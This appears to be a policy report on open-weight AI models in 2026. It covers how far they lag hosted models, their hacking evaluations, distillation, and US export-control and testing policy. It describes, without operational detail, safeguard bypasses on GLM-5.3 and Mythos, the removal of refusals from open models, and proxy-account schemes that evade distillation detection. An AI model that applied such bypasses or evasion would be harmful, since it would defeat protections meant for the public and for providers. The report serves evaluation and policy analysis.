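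The Las Vegas attacker used a hosted model, and its safeguards did not prevent the attack. Nobody has established that the model's answers made a difference, because the attacker was a trained soldier and could have used a search engine. Police learned that the attacker had used the model only because they could examine the attacker's records afterwards, which they can rarely do with a group hiding in territory the government doesn't control.

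Armed groups have turned drones into weapons more clearly than any other technology. Tran reports that researchers documented 440 cases of non-state actors using weaponised drones between 2016 and 2020. International Policy Digest cites a dataset of 1,107 drone attacks by violent non-state actors between 2017 and 2023. Houthi forces from Yemen, for example, struck oil tankers and an airport site in the United Arab Emirates in 2022.

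These figures often appear in discussions of AI proliferation, but they don't measure AI use, because a person can fly a drone by remote control, or program it to follow fixed coordinates, without any AI model. They do show how readily armed groups adopt cheap civilian technology once it works and somebody explains how to use it. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, notes that instructions for building and altering drones circulate openly, and that one enthusiasts' forum has more than 80,000 members. Both lone actors and organised groups now use such material.

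Language models could spread among armed groups as drones have, but their benefits are harder to notice. A fighter can see within an hour whether a drone hits its target. It takes longer to tell whether a model is helping with planning or supplies, and a confident wrong answer can do harm. An insurgent group could therefore adopt drones quickly and still find little use for a chatbot.

### What better evidence would look like

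Investigators would need to record which model an attacker used and where it ran. A captured server may hold the model's weights, and a framework's settings may contain a provider's address, as the LameHug malware did. Cloud companies know who rented their chips. Police who arrest a reseller could match the reseller's customers to known attacks. Cyber agencies could add these details to their incident reports, marking any they don't have as "unknown", and publish totals without naming victims.

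Even careful investigators would miss most of the cases, but overlapping lists can help estimate how many. Biologists use the method to count fish: they tag some, release them, and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. If a cyber agency knows of *A* intrusions that used downloaded models, insurers know of *B*, and *C* are on both lists, the total is roughly

(*A* × *B*) ÷ *C*.

In an invented example where one list has 120 intrusions, the other has 80, and 12 appear on both, the estimate is 800 intrusions, although the two lists together contain only 188. The method assumes that a case on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Large breaches tend to appear on both, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. If the agency mostly handles spies while insurers handle extortion, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Developers' lists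 can't replace either of these because they contain almost no cases of people using downloaded models.

The most useful evidence about armed groups would come from seized phones and laptops and from interviews with former members. Investigators could check the devices for downloaded models and chat histories, and ask former members what they had tried and abandoned. Records of the Chinese military's awarded contracts and delivered systems would be more informative than its requests for bids. Police and intelligence agencies probably already hold some of this material, but researchers can't count it.

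## Whether controls can hold a model back, and for how long

Withholding a dangerous model delays the spread of its capabilities only until open-weight developers match it. In 2026 open-weight models lagged by roughly four to eight months, depending on who measured the gap and how. Governments might lengthen the lag by hindering the companies that publish model weights, but they have little legal power over weights that are already online.

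### How testers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best hosted model was not significantly better. The gap between that date and the day being assessed averaged four months. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average gap of three months.

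"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older hosted one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, so a model that is probably a bit worse can still pass. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap grew to six months.

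Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter rule. Released on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). Judged against those two models, it was five months behind at release. The gap then grew each day and would have passed six months by 28 May if no better open model had come out first. Any average lag therefore includes time spent waiting for the next open release.

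Epoch thinks its estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving the public scores. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and leading companies don't release everything they have.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got a longer lag. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

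1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. It estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared V4 Pro with the progress of American models over time. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

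DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. Its disagreement with CAISI comes largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, where every good model now scores over 90 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

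*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures only how far open models trail hosted ones at hacking. Testers found the older hosted model that performed most like an open one and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. On a simulated company network it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

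CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a separate test of the same model, found its hacking abilities similar to those of a hosted model four months older, and its overall abilities similar to those of one six months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a hacking version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Abilities | Lag |
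|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

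The last three rows do not establish a trend, because the testers used different tasks and the frontier jumped in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. An open model can match the previous generation quickly and then take much longer to match a jump like that. None of the estimates covers biology separately, although the worst scenarios involve it, and the British institute warns against extending its hacking result to anything else.

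### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them at a time. Most of the weights are divided among 896 "experts", and the model selects 16 for each piece of text it processes. K3 therefore needs less computation than its size suggests, although whoever runs it still has to store all the weights.

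K3 did very well on general benchmarks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reported that it ranked second on one widely used index and third on another, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Interconnects concluded that the lag had fallen from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, with six as the best guess. Mowshowitz expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practical work, and noted that Moonshot had run it at maximum effort, using far more text than rivals typically need for similar tests.

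American and British government testers examined K3's hacking ability before its weights came out and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In one test, they gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and scored how far each model got towards exploiting them. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which attackers can run any program on the target, while the leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

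On The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the test shows that K3 can take over a small, undefended network but not how often. An attacker may not need a high success rate. The institute estimated that a full run on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so almost anyone could afford failed attempts with a model at that price.

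Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a further evaluation, which the security company ran on its own servers. K3 was strong on short, well-defined tasks and particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. This is compatible with the government results because exploiting existing access and building a new way in are separate skills. Criminals who buy stolen passwords mainly need to be able to exploit existing access.

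K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the simulated network. GLM-5.2 had similarly never refused in ten of CAISI's tasks that involved building exploits step by step, though it refused most openly malicious requests. Weak refusals matter less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one because a skilled user can remove refusals anyway. They matter mainly for people who use the model unmodified, including those who lack the skill to change it.

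Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would delay publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is about a third of the median time organisations take to resolve flaws they know attackers are exploiting.

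Anthropic tested the finished model and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an obvious interest in this comparison, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

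K3 looked close to the frontier overall but well behind it in hacking. About a month later, another Chinese company published a model that closed much of that gap. A government that had relaxed after seeing K3's results would have had very little time to reconsider.

### What a lag of a few months means

A lag in months says little by itself, because it depends on how much the frontier moves in that time. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of software task that leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If task length doubles every *d* months, then during a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

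2^(*L* ÷ *d*).

With *d* at 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can complete grows 2.2-fold in four months and 4.7-fold in eight. If an open model can complete tasks that take an expert five hours, the best hosted model would manage tasks of about 11 hours if the lag is four months, or about 23 hours if it is eight. The difference between Epoch's and CAISI's estimates of the lag therefore matters a lot to anyone who wants the best available model.

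A model can also be fewer months behind but further behind in capability. The British institute once estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, an eight-month lag meant a twofold difference in task length. At METR's rate, a four-month lag means slightly more than that. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier open models "but the months are denser now".

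These calculations do not measure danger. A model that completes tasks twice as long does not cause twice as much harm, and METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work. As Toner's argument implies, a particular attack requires only a model good enough for it.

Software projects often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update that contains it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch, reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the underlying flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was then six or seven months behind the frontier on Epoch's index. Mozilla could close the gap between publishing a fix and updating users by shipping its fixes faster, which would help against every model, open or hosted.

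### Distillation and theft

American companies could lengthen the lag themselves if Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying. Some copying is well established. In their own papers, Chinese military researchers described using American models' answers as training data. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American frontier models. A proxy network passes requests through many other computers, so one large customer looks like thousands of small ones. Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. Much of the evidence is in the American companies' account records, which outsiders can't check.

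Sources disagree on how much the copying contributes. The two committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Mowshowitz called K3 only "somewhat distilled". Interconnects attributed K3 to a Chinese company's skill at known steps such as preparing data, designing the model and building practice tasks. These accounts can all be partly true, because a developer may distil some abilities and train others in the usual way.

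The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so much worse on hacking tests than on general ones. Distillation could have this effect because hosted models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer who copies their answers collects few good examples. But a developer who simply put less effort into hacking would get the same pattern of scores, so we can't tell from the scores whether distillation was the cause.

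GLM-5.3 is some evidence against the view that distillation explains most of the catching up. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, which should have made its answers hard to collect in bulk. Z.ai still produced GLM-5.3, which has similar exploit-building abilities, within five months. Z.ai might have distilled other American models, including GPT-5.5, or reached Mythos through a customer's account. Even so, restricting Mythos did not prevent another company from building a comparable model before the end of the summer.

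A provider that wants to stop distillation has to spot it among ordinary use. Suppose a developer needs ten million answers from the provider's model to train its own. Through one account, it would have to send over 100,000 requests a day for three months, which any provider would notice. Spread over 5,000 accounts, that is about 22 requests a day from each, which looks like normal use. Providers can instead look for accounts that share payment details or ask suspiciously similar questions. Tighter identity checks would make the copying more expensive, but would also burden honest customers abroad.

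Theft of weights would be more serious because it would eliminate the thief's lag, but there is much less public evidence of it. The leaks RAND cited in 2024 involved models from Meta and Mistral, and the committees' phrase about Beijing using "stolen intelligence" referred to harvested answers. The users who got into Mythos without permission gained access to the model rather than a copy of its weights.

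A lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a spy service would keep quiet and its victim might not know about the theft. If the thief published the stolen model, the owner could recognise it by comparing the weights, but if the thief ran it privately, the published estimates of the lag would not change. Those estimates, from Epoch, CAISI and the British institute, describe what the public can download and do not measure what the most capable intelligence agencies may hold.

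### The order on Mythos and Fable

A government has much more power over a hosted model, as the United States showed in June 2026. Anthropic had itself chosen to limit access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April. By June it had newer versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that an American company had reportedly warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. It could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models worldwide.

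In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the requirement for Fable 5. The department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter.

Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally publishes a rule that lists the goods it controls and the countries or buyers that need a licence. With an "is informed" letter, it privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, and the letter takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly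 to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never sent one this broad, covering every foreign national anywhere.

The order covered people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France. Employers usually comply by checking the citizenship of a few people who work on sensitive projects. For a hosted model, the rule required Anthropic to know the nationality of every user and many of its own staff.

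Mayer Brown found the order legally novel in several ways. The department had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. The department also used a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, to restrict users in every country. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

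The case shows that officials can cut off access to a hosted model within a day, if they accept that defenders will lose access too. But they did not control the capability for long. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about two months after the department lifted the order.

### The law on published weights

American export law is much weaker once a developer has published a model. With some exceptions, the Commerce Department's regulations do not apply to "published" technology and software, meaning anything that anyone can get without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts. A researcher therefore doesn't need a licence to email a published model to a colleague in Beijing, who could also download it directly. The department's 2025 rules controlling the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, also excluded published weights.

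The department could try to narrow this exclusion and require a licence before a developer publishes a dangerous model. In the 1990s it similarly required Americans to get a licence before putting strong encryption code on the internet, because foreigners could download it. They could export the same code in a printed book without a licence. Two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, challenged the rules as violations of free speech.

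Both academics won favourable appeal rulings, but neither case produced a final ruling against the controls. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it let officials block speech before publication. The court withdrew that decision when it agreed to rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court held in Junger's case that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government had relaxed the rules by then, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

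Weights are harder to defend as free speech than source code. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, whereas nobody wrote or can read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3. A judge might see the file as a working machine rather than as speech. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and they publish modified versions to show their results. Even in Junger's case, the court accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason and restricts no more speech than necessary. A licence requirement for a few models that failed a test for biological weapons would be easier to defend than one covering every large model.

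In 1979 a federal judge barred the American magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Withholding an AI model also usually stops working because other people have the same knowledge.

These constitutional limits apply to the American government, so they would not prevent China or Britain from restricting publication by their own companies. But American restrictions would probably have little effect on a company that publishes from Beijing. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires American firms to get a licence before sending it controlled goods or technology.

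### What governments can control after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Kimi K3's size suggests that the chips needed to run it might be one. Moonshot stores most of the weights in about four bits each, so the file takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so keeping the model in memory would take at least 18 of them, and serving many requests at once would take more.

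Running K3 at full speed takes slightly more than the 16 chips that anyone could hold without monitoring under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A fairly strict limit on unmonitored chips would therefore stop a small group from running K3 at full speed, but the group could still run it slowly from ordinary computer memory, or store the weights in fewer bits and lose some quality.

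| What remains to control | Possible measure | Whom it mainly hinders | How they could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that offer the file | Order them to remove it | Casual users | Other copies of the file |
| Cloud companies that run the model | Ban the model or check customers | Criminals and small groups without chips | Hosts in other countries |
| Advanced chips | Licences for export | Companies training the next model | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, cheaper training |
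| Hosted frontier models | Identity checks and limits on bulk use | Companies that distil | Proxy networks and false accounts |

Removing a model's file from download sites is probably the least effective control, since the ARTEX hacking framework kept spreading after GitHub stopped offering it. Controls on cloud companies look more promising for large models. A criminal who must rent 18 chips leaves a payment record and can lose access, much like the user of a hosted model. These controls would hardly affect states and large companies, which have their own chips.

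Small groups may not have to wait long for a model that runs on their own equipment. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less, a result listed on its *Open-weight models* page. If a very large open model matches a hosted one after six months and a small model does so six months later, controls on renting chips could give defenders up to a year, rather than six months, before people without a data centre can run an equivalent model. However, the small models match the frontier on general tests, and they may be further behind in skills that depend on a lot of specialised knowledge.

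Controls on chips and distillation can't affect a model that is already public, but they might delay its successor. Such a delay is hard to notice. If the lag stays at six months, officials could be right that it would have been three without chip controls, but so could critics who say the controls did nothing.

### What would settle the question

Testers could remove much of the disagreement about the lag by running the same private tasks on every major open-weight model as soon as it comes out, and on the best hosted models, including those that companies haven't released. They would need separate results for hacking and biology. They should also report when an open model first reaches a fixed level of danger, since a defender preparing for a particular attack needs that date more than the average lag. A few years of these results would show whether open models take longer to match big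 advances, such as the one in April 2026, than small ones.

A developer could test the effect of distillation by training two copies of a modest model, one on a large set of a hosted model's answers and the other on the same amount of ordinary data, then comparing their skills. This would show what distillation can contribute, but not what it contributed to Kimi K3. A provider could supply better evidence on that by closing a big network of copying accounts and telling government testers when it did so. If the copier's next few models slipped by several months and its competitors' models did not, the accounts probably mattered.

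A court could clarify some of the law. The lawsuit over Fable 5 raised the question of whether access to a hosted model is an export, though the customer may have had less reason to pursue the case once the department lifted the order. Nobody will know how courts treat published weights until the government tries to stop an American developer from releasing a model and the developer sues.

The most important question for policy is how much time controls add. If tighter controls extended the lag before open models could help with a serious biological attack to two or three years, the case for withholding weights would be strong. If the lag stayed near six months no matter how strictly American companies guarded their models, withholding weights would leave time for little more than urgent software repairs.

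## How the United States has responded to open release

The US federal government has never required a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Officials under Joe Biden thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, and officials under Donald Trump want American open models to spread around the world. Both administrations did more about hosted models, which are easier to control. By 2026 the government was treating Chinese open models as a separate problem.

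### Monitoring instead of restriction

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to advise the president on what to do about them. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its advice that July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

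Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of weights, worked on many kinds of task and posed a serious risk to security. For example, it could help non-experts make CBRN weapons, automate the search for software flaws to attack, or evade human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which makes sense because safeguards are easy to remove. The size criterion has become less useful, since Epoch AI found that small models soon catch up with frontier models.

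NTIA considered restricting publication, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because the evidence did not show either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be needed. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk to avoid recommending stricter rules for them than for other equally dangerous technology.

Under the monitoring plan, the government would pay for research and, where appropriate, compel developers to accept audits. It would set thresholds for concern and measure how long open models took to match the best closed ones. If the risks grew, it could restrict access to particular models.

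NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. Measuring how far open models lag behind hosted ones partly solves this problem. If a dangerous ability appears first in a hosted model, officials have some months to decide what to do before an open model matches it. In 2026, testers put the lag at roughly four to eight months, while an ordinary US regulation takes two to three years. The plan could therefore work only if the government had its thresholds and legal powers ready beforehand. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI now measure the lag, but Congress has not given any agency clear power to stop a release.

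### Export controls on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned advanced chips, which American companies could sell freely to close allies, in limited numbers to most other countries, and hardly at all to rivals such as China. But the rule also introduced the first export control on model weights. A company would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most countries if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations.

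The rule exempted published weights because officials had concluded that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model achieves little when people can download a better one. Each advance in open models would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered.

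Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

The control on weights therefore had almost no practical effect. It would probably have done little to stop criminals or terrorists, because an export licence requirement doesn't prevent theft. It would mainly have affected companies that wanted to keep their weights in foreign data centres, where a rival state might steal them more easily.

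### The AI Action Plan

Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order when he returned to office. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models, for instance by giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* notes the plan's strategic argument that leading American open models could become global standards.

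The same month, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from hardware to models and applications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) specifies that the packages must still comply with export controls. Both policies were meant to get other countries to build on American technology before they built on China's.

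The government could encourage companies to publish good open models but couldn't force them to. OpenAI released gpt-oss weeks later, but more than a year after the plan the strongest open models were still Chinese. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

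### Classified tests for hacking ability

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 gave the administration a reason to look at models before their release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House prepared an executive order in May and invited leading AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

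McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking ability. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

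News reports usually describe the government's 30 days as coming before the model's public release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, interprets the order as placing them before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", who get early access to protect critical infrastructure. If that is correct, the public might wait longer than 30 days, and the partners could use the extra time to repair their systems, much as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. The May draft allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

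Participation is voluntary. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump refuses to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Alston & Bird points out in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance to develop or distribute a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department nonetheless used its separate powers over exports to require a licence for foreigners to use Mythos and Fable.

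A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's model may not feel entirely free to skip a voluntary test. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that executives thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework.

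The order's tests cover only hacking, so the ability to guide a novice through making a virus would not make a model a covered model, even though the deadliest misuse scenarios involve biology. Keeping the tests classified stops developers from training models to pass them and avoids giving attackers ideas, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

Trump also issued a national security memorandum that month telling defence and intelligence agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source AI for their missions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

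### The exemption for American open models

On 4 August 2026 officials described the finished testing framework to executives from the leading AI companies. It covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempted American open-weight models. Ramkumar reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. Companies and officials could disagree about what "state of the art" meant.

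That same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, spoke at the Black Hat hacking conference in Las Vegas alongside Misha Laskin, who runs the open-model developer Reflection AI. Cairncross called open source a "vital" part of American AI and wanted to make it "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He thought regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. He preferred a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government share information and respond quickly to problems.

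The administration has argued that open models lower costs, help academic research, and let companies and governments use AI without sending sensitive information to a vendor. These are good reasons to want open models, but not to skip a month of government testing before release, since testing would delay the release but preserve all those benefits. Officials may have worried that even a voluntary test would hold back small American companies competing with free Chinese models.

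Nextgov/FCW questioned how the administration would assess the risks of a technology it wants everyone to adopt. The objection is particularly strong because nobody can recall an open model, so testing it before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous one from spreading. The exemption therefore removed testing for the American models where testing could make the most difference.

The exemption probably did little to weaken security at first, because American open models weren't good enough at hacking to qualify. Even three months later, open-weight models failed most of the hard hacking challenges in Reflection AI's tests. Exempting weak models does no harm, but they would also have passed a test.

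The White House may have reconsidered its exemption for US open-weight models within days. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models in testing once they reached frontier-level abilities. The reversal may have been smaller than it seemed, since Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) had already mentioned on 5 August that exempt models might face review if their abilities jumped. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders could not check what it covered.

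Even with that change, the threshold could be in the wrong place. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By August, stronger hosted models had appeared, so an open model as good as Mythos Preview might no longer count as state of the art, even though it would be the most capable hacking tool that anyone could download. Z.ai published a model of roughly that capability, GLM-5.3, that summer. A threshold fixed at the level of Mythos Preview would cover an American equivalent, but one that rises with the frontier might not.

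On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress were calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc". Two weeks later the White House named 15 technologies critical to national security, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was not among them. A list of broad fields needn't mention every kind of AI model, but Cairncross's enthusiasm for open weights had evidently not yet made them an official priority.

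### The debate over Chinese models

By mid-June 2026, before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, a panel of several US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the question more urgent. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building a platform to distill American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Writing on 24 July in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration was certain to list some Chinese companies. Both officials objected to the theft of American technology,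 which is a different problem from criminals downloading the resulting models.

Some people wanted to go further and ban the models altogether. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) described the argument in Silicon Valley over such a ban. A source close to the administration had told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

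The measures under discussion would have quite different effects:

| Measure | What it would do | Effect on American users | Effect on a criminal abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity listing | Require a licence to send the developer controlled goods or technology | They could still download the model | None from the current model, though the next one might take longer |
| Sanctions | Stop Americans from doing business with the developer | Large hosts might be unable to sign the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires | Almost none |
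| Liability for hosts | Let victims sue companies that run the model for misusers | Fewer hosts and stricter checks on customers | They would need their own chips or a foreign host |
| Ban | Make it illegal to use or offer the model | They would lose a cheap and capable tool | Almost none |

Liability for hosts is the only measure in the table aimed mainly at misuse, and it would work best for models too large to run at home. But a court would need evidence that a particular model contributed to an attack, and investigators often lack it. Cautious hosts might also respond by refusing security work, leaving defenders without their help, as happened to Hugging Face when hosted models refused to analyse a break-in at the company.

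A ban might face legal trouble as well. The main US sanctions law prevents the president from restricting imports of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A court would have to decide whether a file of model weights counts as informational material.

Uren argued against a ban because Chinese open models fill a gap that leading American companies have left. They are cheap, a company can run them on its own hardware, and they had just proved useful at Hugging Face. Uren also doubted that distillation fully explained the models' performance, citing Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't think it could account for Kimi K3's. Ball's doubt is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if officials blamed distillation. But Uren expected that open-weight models would soon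 be able to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and that someone would remove their safeguards.

In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly made millions of requests to American models, partly through grey-market resellers called "transfer stations". Their software switched automatically to another route if an American provider blocked one.

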